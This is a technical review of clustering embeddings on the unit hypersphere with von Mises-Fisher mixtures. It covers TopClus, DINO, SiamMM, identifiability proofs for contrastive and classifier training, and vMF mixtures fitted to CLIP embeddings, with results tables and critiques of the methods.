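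The equivalence is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The formula determines the probability of each word given an embedding, but not how the embeddings are distributed. Embeddings that fall into 100 broad groups could give the same word probabilities. The unstable clusters and the lack of visible groups in a plot are better evidence that direct clustering fails.

Meng and colleagues give two further reasons. Distances become less informative in 768 dimensions, and BERT lacks a good embedding for a whole document. TopClus therefore learns a document embedding as a weighted average of the document's word embeddings, with larger weights for words that indicate a topic.

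The TopClus encoder maps each BERT embedding to a unit vector in 100 dimensions, and a decoder maps it back. TopClus models the unit vectors as draws from a vMF mixture whose components, the topics, have equal weights and a shared κ of 10. The responsibilities are therefore a softmax over cosines with a temperature of 0.1. Training combines three losses.

The **clustering loss** makes topics distinct. If pᵢₖ is the responsibility of topic k for word i, and sₖ = Σᵢ pᵢₖ is the size of the topic, the algorithm sets a target

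qᵢₖ ∝ pᵢₖ² / sₖ

and trains the encoder and the topic centres to bring p closer to q. Squaring makes the assignment more confident. With two equally large topics, responsibilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give targets of 0.69 and 0.31. Dividing by sₖ favours small topics, so if the first topic is three times as large as the second, the targets become 0.43 and 0.57. Ordinary EM moves only the components, but here the embeddings move as well.

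The **document loss** makes topics useful as summaries of documents. The decoder maps the topic centres back into BERT's space, and their average, weighted by the document's responsibilities, is trained to match the average embedding of the document's nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The **preservation loss** is the squared difference between each BERT embedding and the decoder's reconstruction of it. It penalizes the encoder for discarding information about the word that the BERT embedding contains. Training starts with this loss alone, then uses k-means on the sphere to choose starting centres, and then applies all three losses for 20 passes through the data.

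Meng and colleagues tested TopClus with 100 topics on about 32,000 *New York Times* articles and 29,000 Yelp reviews. In one test, people tried to pick out a word from another topic that had been mixed in with a topic's top words. The table shows the share of these intruders they found, along with diversity, the share of unique words among all the topics' top words. LDA (latent Dirichlet allocation), the standard topic model, treats a document as a mix of topics and a topic as a set of word probabilities. CorEx and ETM are later alternatives.

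| Method | Intruders found, *Times* | Intruders found, Yelp | Diversity, *Times* | Diversity, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| CorEx | 0.77 | 0.43 | – | – |
| ETM | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| TopClus | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

(CorEx has no diversity score because its topics cannot share words.) TopClus also grouped the *Times* articles better, with an NMI of 0.46 against their subject labels, compared with 0.41 for the next-best method.

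The paper's main ablation compares the finished model with its state before joint training, when the encoder had learned only to preserve BERT's embeddings and k-means had found the clusters. The earlier version had worse topics and document clusters, and both improved as training continued. Plots of the embeddings show no clear groups at the start but well-separated ones by the eighth pass. Joint training therefore helps, but Meng and colleagues don't remove the losses one at a time or try an unconstrained 100-dimensional space, so it is unclear how much the sphere itself contributes.

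### A topic model that leaves the encoder alone

More recent work suggests that choosing a better encoder can make retraining unnecessary. *vMF Sentence LDA* (Kobayashi, Murayama and Izumi, 2026) uses a pretrained sentence encoder with 384 dimensions, of a type usually trained on cosine similarity. The method, which belongs to case (a), scales each sentence embedding to length one, models each topic as a vMF distribution, and gives each document its own mix of topics.

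The vMF model was tested on ten collections of documents, each about one broad subject, using 10, 20 and 30 topics for each collection. A classifier then predicted each document's finer category from its mix of topics. The vMF model gave the highest accuracy of nine models in 27 of the 30 tests. It beat a similar model based on word counts by 5.0 percentage points on average. Ordinary LDA was most accurate in the other three tests, all on sports articles.

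Kobayashi and colleagues also replaced the vMF distributions with Gaussians to see where the model's advantage came from. Gaussians with a full covariance matrix did 22.4 points worse, because each topic had 73,920 covariance parameters and often only a few hundred sentences. Gaussians with a single variance did exactly as well as the vMF model on average, but scored 3.7 points below it when they used embeddings that had not been scaled to unit length. The advantage therefore seems to come from unit length and round clusters rather than from the vMF formula. This makes sense because a Gaussian with a single variance becomes a vMF distribution when restricted to the sphere.

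The study doesn't include TopClus, so it can't settle which approach finds better topics.

### DINO as a vMF mixture

Some image encoders learn by clustering. DINO trains a student network and a teacher network without labels, showing them differently altered copies of the same image. Each network compares its embedding with 65,536 prototypes, and the student learns to match the teacher's assignment. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

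Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024), in *DINO as a von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model*, showed that these assignments are close to the responsibilities of a vMF mixture. For a unit-length embedding y, the student gives prototype wₖ a probability proportional to exp(wₖ·y/τ). The matching vMF component has

μₖ = wₖ / ‖wₖ‖,  κₖ = ‖wₖ‖ / τ.

If every prototype has length one, κ is 1/τ for all of them, which is 10 for the student. The teacher uses a lower temperature, which makes its targets more confident. DINO also subtracts a running average from each prototype's score in the teacher, which keeps all the images from being assigned to one prototype. Subtraction alone could still leave every image spread evenly over the prototypes, but the teacher's low temperature prevents that.

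DINO leaves out the normalising constant C_d(κ), which cancels when all prototypes have length one. When their lengths can vary, a prototype can raise its score for every embedding on its side of the sphere just by getting longer. Normalising only the embeddings therefore leaves a scale loophole in the prototypes. With the constant included, lengthening a prototype raises its score only for embeddings close to it in direction.

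DINO's public code lets prototype lengths vary in a small model, which improves accuracy, but fixes them at one in a larger model because training is otherwise unstable. Govindarajan and colleagues suspected that the instability came from omitting the von Mises–Fisher normalizing constant C_d(κ), so they added log C_d(κ) to each score. The larger model then trained stably with free lengths, which supports their explanation.

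The constant raised the small model's accuracy only from 70.18% to 70.21% with a nearest-neighbour classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Calculating the running average from probabilities instead of scores brought it to 70.87%. These figures are averages of two runs, so the differences may partly be noise. The larger model benefited more. For iBOT, a method derived from DINO, the modified version raised accuracy from 46.0% to 51.6% with one labelled image per class.

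In the larger original model, 54,877 of the 65,536 prototypes were near-duplicates of one another, and none of them was the best match for any image. They pointed exactly away from the average embedding, because training had pushed the unused prototypes as far from the data as possible. With the constant restored, the largest set of duplicates had 1,208 members. There were still only 928 distinct prototypes, so the number of prototypes in a model is a poor measure of how many concepts it has learned.

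Restoring the constant also made κ more informative. Images assigned to prototypes with a higher κ were easier to classify, while prototype length in the original small model showed no clear pattern of this kind.

### Learning the mixture and the encoder together

*SiamMM* estimates a vMF mixture explicitly during training. On each pass through ImageNet, it assigns images to clusters, estimates every cluster's μ and κ, and trains the encoder to pull each embedding towards its five nearest centres. It starts with 100,000 clusters and repeatedly merges those that are unusually close together.

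The number of clusters ended near 1,000, the number of ImageNet classes, and starting from 25,000 or 50,000 gave about the same result. The final number depends on a merging threshold that the paper recommends tuning for each dataset, so the match with the number of classes is less significant than it seems. The clusters agreed well with the class labels, which training had not used. Their adjusted mutual information with the labels, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60, compared with 0.53 for the best earlier method. Some clusters instead reflected textures or backgrounds that several classes shared.

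Estimating a separate κ for each cluster raised the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output only slightly, from 72.9% to 73.2%. Starting with more clusters and merging them down to about 1,000 gave 73.0%, compared with 71.6% when the number was fixed at 1,000.

### Encoders for a model's internals

A researcher could train an encoder with unit-length outputs on another model's activations or neurons, or on attributions, which estimate how much each part of a model contributed to an output. No method published in 2025 or 2026 seems to do exactly this to find clusters, but several come close.

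*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) modifies the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An ordinary SAE scores each direction by its dot product with the activation, which grows with the activation's length. The modified version subtracts a learned offset from the activation to get x, then multiplies the cosine between x and each direction by e^b ‖x‖^a, where a and b are learned. The score does not depend on ‖x‖ when a = 0 and is proportional to it when a = 1. The encoder normalises its inputs and dictionary directions, but it outputs a list of feature strengths rather than a unit vector.

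*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) uses a unit-norm constraint for interpretability, in an autoencoder with four or five dimensions, but its inputs are colours rather than another model's activations. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) scales attribution vectors from a language model to a fixed size, as an analyst would in case (a). Yu, Garg and colleagues train a set of codes on a language model's activations, but represent each concept by the plain average of its members. To merge a language model's "experts" (specialised subnetworks), *SLEM* (2026) trains a vMF autoencoder on their weights.

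### The circularity objection

A loss that rewards tight clusters will tend to produce them, so their tightness is no evidence about the model under study. TopClus shows how strong this effect can be. Its κ of 10 in 100 dimensions corresponds to an R̄ of only 0.10. If words scattered this widely, a typical word would have a cosine of 0.1 with its own topic's centre. Assuming cosines of zero with the other 99 centres, the topic's responsibility for that word would be about 3%, whereas a responsibility of 97% would require a cosine of 0.8.

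The clustering loss rewards confident responsibilities, so it pushes the encoder to make clusters far tighter than the distribution the model assumes. Fitting a vMF mixture afterwards to clusters with an R̄ of 0.8 would give a κ of about 220, but that value would mostly reflect the loss. Cluster sizes are also suspect, because the loss favours equal ones.

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, is the extreme case. It occurs in classifiers that continue training after they label every training example correctly. The embeddings of each class converge towards a single point, and the class averages, measured from the overall average, spread out at equal angles. If collapse were complete on the sphere, every class would have an R̄ of 1 and an infinite κ. With K classes, the cosine between any two of these centred averages would be −1/(K − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes.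 OFAG's penalty on close prototypes favours the same arrangement.

A flexible enough network can reach this arrangement with any labels. If it memorises shuffled labels for the training images, the clusters can be just as tight, although the classes no longer mean anything.

The strength of the objection depends on which model is being studied. DINO's clusters are real features of DINO, even though its training encouraged them. TopClus passes BERT's embeddings through a new encoder, so a gap between two topics may come from that encoder rather than from BERT. The objection is also weaker for which items are grouped together than for how tightly they are grouped. *SiamMM*'s loss never used ImageNet's labels, so its clusters' agreement with those labels is evidence that they reflect something real about the images.

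### Preservation, held-out tests and controls

A preservation loss limits how much information about the original embeddings the new encoder can discard, but it doesn't preserve distances. Suppose the original embeddings are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. An encoder could send the lower half to an arc from 0 to 10 degrees and the upper half to an arc from 90 to 100 degrees. A flexible decoder could reverse this almost perfectly, so the preservation loss would be close to zero even though the encoder had split a continuous line into two clusters. An analyst should therefore check whether inputs that were neighbours in the original space are still neighbours in the new one.

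A held-out test is stronger if it measures something the loss did not reward. New inputs alone are not enough, because an encoder trained to sharpen clusters will sharpen them on new inputs too. OFAG was trained on 80,000 synthetic graphs with known groups, then frozen and applied to ten real datasets, so its clusters could not have been fitted to the real data. Its mean NMI with the real categories was 0.395, compared with 0.385 for the best method fitted to each graph separately and 0.152 for k-means.

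For interpretation, the best test of a cluster is whether it predicts how the original model behaves. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) treats each cluster of attributions as a hypothesis that its examples rely on a similar mechanism. Its method uses 60% of a set of 1,000 examples to search for a circuit, a small part of the model that accounts for the behaviour, and then checks which examples in a held-out 20% the circuit explains. The same test would work for clusters from a unit-norm encoder.

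Controls show how high a score can be when there is nothing to find. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on six language models reconstructed activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.984. A baseline with randomly permuted inputs still reached 0.584, which might have looked like partial success if reported alone.

An analyst can test whether an encoder's clusters reflect groups in the data by shuffling each coordinate separately across the inputs and training the same encoder on the result. Shuffling destroys any groups but keeps the range of values in each coordinate. A stricter control uses artificial embeddings drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. If the control data produce clusters as tight as those from the real data, the tightness is an artefact of training.

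Another control uses embeddings from an untrained copy of the model. Clusters that also appear there probably come from the inputs or the model's architecture rather than from anything the model learned. Meng and colleagues report neither kind of control for TopClus, so their results don't show how much of the topic structure was already in BERT.

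## When training on the sphere recovers the true structure

Controls can show that an encoder has added structure, but not how tightly the training loss constrains the arrangement of its embeddings. If very different arrangements minimise the loss equally well, the clusters in any one of them partly depend on the random seed, whereas if all the best solutions agree, the clusters depend only on the data and the loss. A representation is identifiable when every best solution gives the same embeddings, up to a stated kind of transformation. The kind of transformation determines whether the clusters stay the same from one run to the next.

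Identifiability proofs assume that hidden causes produce each input, such as the position, colour and lighting of an object in a photograph. The causes form a vector z, and an unknown generator g turns them into an observation x = g(z). The encoder f turns x into an embedding, so h(z) = f(g(z)) gives the embedding as a function of the causes. An identifiability theorem limits how far h(z) can differ from z.

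### Rotations, linear maps and unlimited freedom

For clustering by angle, recovery up to a rotation is as good as perfect recovery. (A rotation here can include a reflection. Formally it is an orthogonal matrix A, one for which AᵀA is the identity.) A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged:

(Ax)·(Ay) = xᵀAᵀAy = x·y

A vMF density depends on an embedding and a mean direction only through their dot product. Multiplying every embedding and mean direction by the orthogonal matrix A therefore leaves the responsibilities unchanged, provided the weights and concentrations stay the same. A vMF mixture thus finds the same groups in the original and transformed embeddings, as long as EM starts from matching initial parameters.

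Recovery up to an invertible linear map is weaker, because such a map can stretch some directions more than others. Tripling the first axis, as in the recommender example, also changes which two of three points are closest in angle.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | After tripling the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| (1, −1) and (0, 1) | −0.71 | −0.32 |

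Sorting the points into two groups by angle puts (1, 1) with (0, 1) before the stretch and with (1, −1) after it. This difference matters to people who cluster by angle, but people who only want to train classifiers can often ignore it, because a linear classifier can do equally well on either version.

Some training problems leave even more freedom. If points are spread evenly over an ordinary sphere, they stay evenly spread when the sphere is twisted about its vertical axis, with each level turning by a different angle. A loss that depends only on their overall distribution is therefore the same before and after the twist, even though the twist separates points that used to be neighbours. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) cites a general 2019 proof by Locatello and colleagues that nobody can recover separate causes from unlabelled data without assumptions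 about both the model and the data.

If two training runs each recover the causes up to a rotation, their embeddings differ only by a rotation. The reverse does not hold, because both runs could distort the causes in the same way.

### Contrastive training with uniform causes

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that one common way of training on the sphere, an example of case (b), recovers the causes up to a rotation. The training is contrastive, like CLIP's. It raises the cosine between the embeddings of two related inputs, x and x̃, and lowers the cosine between x and a number of unrelated inputs xᵢ, called negatives. The loss for one pair is

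−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ)/τ)) ]

where τ is the temperature. The theorem has six premises:

1. The causes have a uniform distribution on a unit hypersphere with as many dimensions as the embedding.
2. Given an input with causes z, the causes of its partner follow a vMF distribution with mean direction z and the same κ for every input.
3. The generator never turns two different sets of causes into the same observation, and both it and the encoder are smooth.
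4. The number of negatives grows without limit.
5. The encoder is flexible enough to reproduce the distribution of partners, and its temperature suits that distribution (for unit-length embeddings, τ = 1/κ).
6. Training reaches the global minimum of the loss.

The encoder then recovers the causes up to a rotation and a constant scale, and for unit-length embeddings the scale is one.

The proof begins with the negatives. When there are very many of them, their sum behaves like an average over all inputs. Because the causes are uniform, this average is proportional to an integral over the whole hypersphere, which is the normalising constant of a vMF distribution. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the distribution that the encoder implies,

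q(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ).

Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Setting them equal, with τ = 1/κ, gives

h(z)·h(z̃) = z·z̃

for every pair, so the encoder preserves all dot products.

A map that preserves dot products must be a rotation. If d sets of causes e₁, …, e_d are at right angles to one another, their embeddings are too, so the embeddings can serve as new axes. The coordinate of h(z) along the new axis h(eᵢ) is h(z)·h(eᵢ) = z·eᵢ, which is the coordinate of z along the old axis eᵢ, so the encoder has only changed the axes. Zimmermann and colleagues reach the same conclusion by taking derivatives, which is why they need the smoothness premise. Zaliaduonis and colleagues later proved the theorem without it.

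Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten artificial causes and a random neural network as the generator. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true causes that a linear function of the embeddings explains. When all the distributions matched the theorem's assumptions, R² was 99.42%, compared with 66.98% for the raw observations and 99.71% for an encoder trained directly on the true causes. R² was above 99.8% even when the partners had a different κ or a distribution of another shape.

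A high R² only shows a linear relation, which could include stretching. But a linear map that keeps every vector on the unit hypersphere at length one can't stretch any direction, so it has to be a rotation. As long as the causes cover the whole sphere, linear recovery under the unit-norm constraint is therefore recovery up to a rotation.

### A uniform distribution has no clusters

The theorem's first premise, that the causes are uniformly distributed on the sphere, is a problem for anyone who wants to find clusters, because a uniform distribution has none. Even if training recovered the causes perfectly, a mixture fitted to them would divide the sphere into arbitrary pieces.

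Zimmermann and colleagues also tested causes that cluster around one direction instead. Recovery remained good until the causes were more concentrated than the related pairs, and then fell sharply. At that point an input's partner is no more similar to it than a random negative, so the pairs contain no useful information. This suggests that training can recover the structure inside a cluster only if related pairs are closer together than cluster members usually are. The test used only one cluster, so it doesn't show how well training recovers several at once.

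In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) drop the uniform premise for models that predict the next embedding in a sequence from earlier ones. In their proof, only the distribution of the next embedding given the past has to match the truth. The overall distribution can have any shape, including one with clusters. If the encoder gives different inputs different embeddings and the predictions cover the whole space of causes, the encoder recovers the causes up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). This holds for both Gaussian and vMF predictions. In a simulation of a moving dot with Gaussian predictions, R² was 0.94. For unit-length embeddings and causes that cover the whole sphere, the affine map would again have to be a rotation.

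### Classes as vMF clusters

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the causes of the data form clusters, one per class. Each class c has a unit vector v_c, and the causes of its members follow a vMF distribution around v_c. All classes are equally common and have the same κ, and no flat slice through the sphere contains all of their vectors. The network is trained as an ordinary classifier and gives class c a probability proportional to exp(β w_c·f(x)), where w_c is a learned weight vector and β a learned scale.

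The proof uses the fact that, in this setting, the true probability of class c is the responsibility of a vMF mixture, which is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). A classifier that minimises the cross-entropy loss must output exactly these probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two classes a and b gives

β (w_a − w_b)·h(z) = κ (v_a − v_b)·z.

The right side is linear in z, and the classes point in enough different directions that these equations force h to be linear too.

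Reizinger and colleagues also prove the result for DIET, a method that treats each training image and its altered copies as a separate class. At the optimum, images from the same true class have identical weight vectors, so the true classes can be recovered without anyone supplying them.

Whether the linear map is a rotation depends on what training scales to length one.

| Embeddings have length one | Weight vectors have length one | Relation of embeddings to causes |
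|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | rotation |
| yes | no | rotation |
| no | yes | rotation and a constant scale, given enough classes |
| no | no | any invertible linear map |

An ordinary classifier belongs in the last row, and scaling its embeddings afterwards, as in case (a), does not undo the stretching.

The result in the third row requires more classes than Reizinger and colleagues state. They ask for at least 2d classes in general positions, which is four in the plane. But any four points on a circle also lie on other ellipses, and turning such an ellipse into a circle gives a stretched solution whose weight vectors still have length one. Ruling this out takes five points in the plane and d(d + 3)/2 in d dimensions. For 768 dimensions that is 296,064 classes, so in practice the guarantee of a rotation comes from constraining the embeddings.

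Whitening partly fixes the problem in the last row. The Mahalanobis cosine stays the same under any invertible linear map, not only under stretching separate axes, so two ideal runs of an ordinary classifier have the same cosines after whitening. These cosines match those between the true causes only if the causes are centred and vary equally in every direction.

### How well classifiers recover artificial causes

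Reizinger and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers on 1,000 artificial examples whose causes followed the assumed vMF distributions.

| Dimensions | Classes | κ | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 97.2 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 82.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 65.5 |

Recovery is nearly perfect in five dimensions but much worse in 20, and real embeddings have hundreds. It is worst for the tightest clusters, which an analyst would probably find most convincing. With κ = 50 in five dimensions, members have an average cosine of about 0.96 with their class vector. The paper suggests that altered copies of different examples overlap too much in this setting. Gaps between the clusters may also contribute, since they contain few examples to determine where the clusters lie relative to one another.

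Cluster centres seem easier to recover than individual members. When the researchers gave every example its own label, in ten dimensions with unit-length weight vectors, R² was 99.6% for the class vectors and 92.5% for the causes. They also directly measured how much the recovered map stretched the space and found that the map differed from a rotation by about 0.01.

Their evidence from images is weaker. They trained classifiers to recognise objects in several sets of controlled pictures, then tried to read off other properties with a linear function. For a convolutional network, the predictions correlated at 0.71 to 0.99 with properties such as position and size, which were not in the training labels. On ImageNet photographs with human annotations, linear classifiers also predicted most annotated properties better than chance, though some, such as brightness, could be predicted from an untrained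 network too. The networks therefore keep information in a form that a linear function can read, but a stretched representation would pass the same tests, so these results are little evidence that angles, and therefore clusters, are right.

### Nearly optimal is not enough

Both theorems describe the global minimum of the loss with unlimited data. Real training uses finite data and stops somewhere near a minimum, which doesn't guarantee that the embeddings are nearly right. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models that compute probabilities from dot products between an embedding and one vector per output, including ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the space, their embeddings differ only by an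 invertible linear map. But if the probabilities are only very close, the embeddings can be completely different.

A confident classifier gives almost all the probability to one class, so which class comes second hardly matters. Clusters can therefore swap places, along with their output vectors, with almost no change in the model's probabilities. In one constructed pair of models, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' probabilities from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of their embeddings stayed near 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that a linear map relates them perfectly.

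The same thing happened in practice when Nielsen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier twice with two-dimensional embeddings. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), and each class formed a cluster in both runs, but the angles between the clusters changed. The similarity between the two runs' embeddings was 0.55. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. A mixture with too few components might therefore merge trucks with ships in one run and with horses in the other.

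This problem is unusually severe in two dimensions, because a cluster on a circle has only two neighbours. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar embeddings, so larger models may do better than the worst case.

Finite data creates a further problem for Reizinger and colleagues' theorem. The theorem assumes that classes overlap, so the best classifier is never fully certain. But a network that fits every label in a finite dataset can grow more and more certain until neural collapse erases the differences between members of a class, although the class vectors may survive.

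### Classes that differ in tightness or size

Equal κ and equally common classes are unrealistic assumptions, but they may matter less than they seem to. If classes a and b have different concentrations, the logarithm of the ratio of their true probabilities is

(κ_a v_a − κ_b v_b)·z + constant.

The constant contains the normalising constants and the class frequencies. Reizinger and colleagues' classifier cannot represent it, but most classifiers can, because they add a learned number, called a bias, to each class's score. The rest is still linear in z. An ideal classifier with a bias for each class and weight vectors of any length should therefore recover the causes up to a linear map and perhaps a shift. With unit-length embeddings and causes that cover the sphere, this is again a rotation.

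### Pairs that leave some causes unchanged

A more serious problem with the pairs used in contrastive training is that the theorem assumes all causes vary equally between them. Image encoders usually learn from altered copies of a picture, made for example by cropping it or changing its colours. These copies differ strongly in some causes and hardly at all in others, such as the kind of object.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues study the case where some causes, u, stay the same within a pair and the others, v, change. They prove that a rotation is then no longer the best solution. An encoder that shrinks v slightly and rescales the result to length one has a lower loss than any rotation, because the two members of a pair differ only in v.

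This can sharpen clusters artificially. As an exaggerated example, suppose the encoder halves v. Two inputs at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) share the fixed cause u, and their cosine rises from 0.28 to 0.75. Two inputs at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) differ in u, and their cosine falls from −0.28 to −0.75. Groups that share u are therefore tighter and further apart in the embedding than in the true causes, so a measured κ would partly reflect the choice of alterations.

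Zaliaduonis and colleagues found much greater damage than a slight stretch when they trained encoders on artificial causes in three dimensions. When all causes varied, R² was at least 0.99 for each of five generators. When one cause was fixed, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of them and to 0.72 for the fifth, a spiral. A flexible encoder can reach the lowest possible loss by ignoring v and spreading u over the whole sphere, which probably explains the low scores. Encoders designed to invert the particular generator still recovered the causes well, with an R² of at least 0.88. The architecture can therefore make up for poor pairs, but only if the designer knows a lot about how the data were generated.

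In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) consider a less extreme case, in which every cause varies but some vary more than others. They add a learned weight for each dimension to the loss and prove that the encoder then recovers the causes up to rotations among those that vary equally, which preserves all cosines. The proof still requires the causes to be uniformly distributed. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the modified loss recovered more of the information that ordinary contrastive training discards, but classification accuracy fell. An encoder can therefore classify better while preserving the arrangement of the causes less well.

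### Causes that do not lie on a sphere

Many causes don't fit naturally on a sphere because they vary between two limits. An object's position along a table is limited by the table's ends, and brightness has a minimum and a maximum. The possible values of several independent causes of this kind fill a box.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with 250,000 computer-generated pictures of an object under a spotlight. They drew the values of ten causes, including the object's position, rotation and colour, uniformly from a box. The table shows how well different encoders recovered these causes.

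| Embedding space | Related pairs | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| box | nearby causes | 96.73 |
| unlimited | nearby causes | 96.43 |
| sphere | nearby causes | 65.74 |
| sphere | altered copies of one picture | 45.51 |

The unit-norm constraint is harmful here because no linear map can turn a box into a sphere. The last row, which is closest to how people usually train image encoders, has the lowest score. Leaving the embedding space unbounded barely lowered the score, so an analyst who trains a new encoder without good reason to expect the causes to lie on a sphere could compare it with an unconstrained one.

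For causes in a box, Zimmermann and colleagues prove recovery up to an affine map if the loss uses a distance that matches how the pairs vary. *DSReg* (2026) describes a recent proof of a stronger result for Gaussian causes, in which a method that predicts one embedding from another recovers the causes up to a rotation, with no sphere involved. Rotations preserve cosines, so an analyst could scale these embeddings to length one after training, as in case (a), and get the same clusters as from the true causes. *DSReg* itself proposes a method intended to recover each cause separately, which would help interpret individual coordinates but isn't necessary for clustering by angle.

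## What a cluster means in a finished model

Clustering the embeddings of a finished model, case (a), avoids the circularity of training a new encoder. But an analyst who names a cluster "cat" usually means more than that its embeddings point in similar directions. The analyst might mean that the cluster separates pictures of cats from other pictures, that an image assigned 65% to it is 65% cat, or that the model relies on a "cat" direction. These claims need different evidence, and the second is usually false.

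### Visual concepts in an image network

Researchers interpreted clusters of unit-length vectors as concepts several years before CLIP. In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. One of its middle layers produces a vector of 512 numbers for each position on a grid over the image, so each vector describes a patch. They took 100 random vectors from every picture of a vehicle, scaled them to length one and grouped them with k-means. They needed about 200 clusters for each type of vehicle and called these clusters "visual concepts".

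Patches in the same cluster looked very similar, and many clusters corresponded to a part of a vehicle. To measure how well clusters detected parts, Wang and colleagues used pictures in which people had marked a few points on each vehicle, such as wheels and headlights. For each type of point, they picked the cluster that detected it best. The table gives the mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. In the table, a filter is one of the layer's 512 coordinates, and the supervised classifier is one that learned from the marked points.

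| Detector | Cars | Bicycles | Motorbikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single filter | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Best cluster | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Supervised classifier | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The clusters did better than single coordinates, even though there were more coordinates than clusters to choose from. This supports the idea that the network encodes vehicle parts in directions that involve many coordinates.

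However, clusters and parts did not match one to one. A cluster that responds to side windows is likely to respond to front and back windows too, and several clusters usually detected each marked point well. A single cluster was a rough detector, and much of the useful information was in which clusters occurred together. Wang and colleagues got much better results when several clusters voted on where a part was, and this voting model beat deep networks trained for the task when large areas of the vehicle were hidden.

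The figures in the table come from k-means. Wang and colleagues also tried a vMF mixture with one shared concentration and got similar results.

### A vMF mixture for CLIP

Yu, Liu and colleagues use their vMF mixture of CLIP embeddings to describe images. For each image, they compute the responsibility of each of the 500 components, then list the ten keywords for each of the highest-scoring components.

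They check these descriptions against human-written captions using a score called Semantic Relevance. A text encoder embeds the keywords as one set and the caption's nouns and verbs as another. The score is one minus the Hausdorff distance between the sets, which is the largest distance from any word in either set to its nearest word in the other. A single word with no close match in the other set can therefore lower the score.

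| Method | Semantic Relevance | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| MSAE (a sparse autoencoder for CLIP) | 0.530 | 14.6 |
| TextSpan | 0.538 | 29.4 |
| SPLICE | 0.655 | 132.7 |
| vMF mixture | 0.673 | 9.8 |

SPLICE represents an embedding as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large vocabulary, which requires solving an optimisation problem for every image. The mixture is faster because it mostly needs one matrix multiplication.

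The advantage in relevance is less certain. With three keywords per component instead of ten, the mixture scores 0.644, which is below SPLICE. Adding keywords raises the score steadily, but going from 70 components to 500 raises it only from 0.670 to 0.673. A score that changes so little between 70 broad clusters and 500 narrow ones can't show that the narrow ones are meaningful. The mixture's keywords also resemble the captions they are compared with ("street, people, table"), while SPLICE's sometimes include words that few people would put in a caption, such as "vitamin" or "hvac". The paper doesn't report a score for the keywords of a randomly chosen component, which would show how much of the 0.673 comes from vocabulary alone.

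### What the density test compares

The fitted mixture also gives every image a density, which should be low for images unlike those in the collection. Yu and colleagues tested whether this density separates MS-COCO photographs from those in another collection, OpenImages, after removing the categories that the two share. They set a threshold that accepts 95% of the MS-COCO images and counted how many OpenImages photographs it also accepts. A lower count is better.

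| Method | Outsiders accepted, all MS-COCO images (%) | Outsiders accepted, rare concepts only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel (compares images with unrelated labels) | 56.5 | 38.8 |
| Single Gaussian on whitened embeddings | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| vMF mixture | 48.0 | 33.5 |

The mixture did best in both columns. Its density was also less biased against rare concepts in captions. Using density to tell common captions from rare ones gave an AUROC of 0.58 for the mixture and 0.78 for the Gaussian, where 0.5 means no bias. The gains were less consistent on two other image-text models. For BLIP-2, the share of outsiders accepted in the rare-concept test fell only from 46.7% to 45.6%.

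Yu and colleagues conclude that a hyperspherical mixture describes CLIP better than a Gaussian does. But their Gaussian is a single one, and its log-density at a whitened embedding y is

constant − ‖y‖²/2,

which depends only on the length of y. The vMF mixture discards that length and uses only the direction. The two methods therefore differ both in the number of components and in the information they use. A mixture of 500 Gaussians would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't test one. Having many components may account for the whole gain, so the result is not evidence for the sphere.

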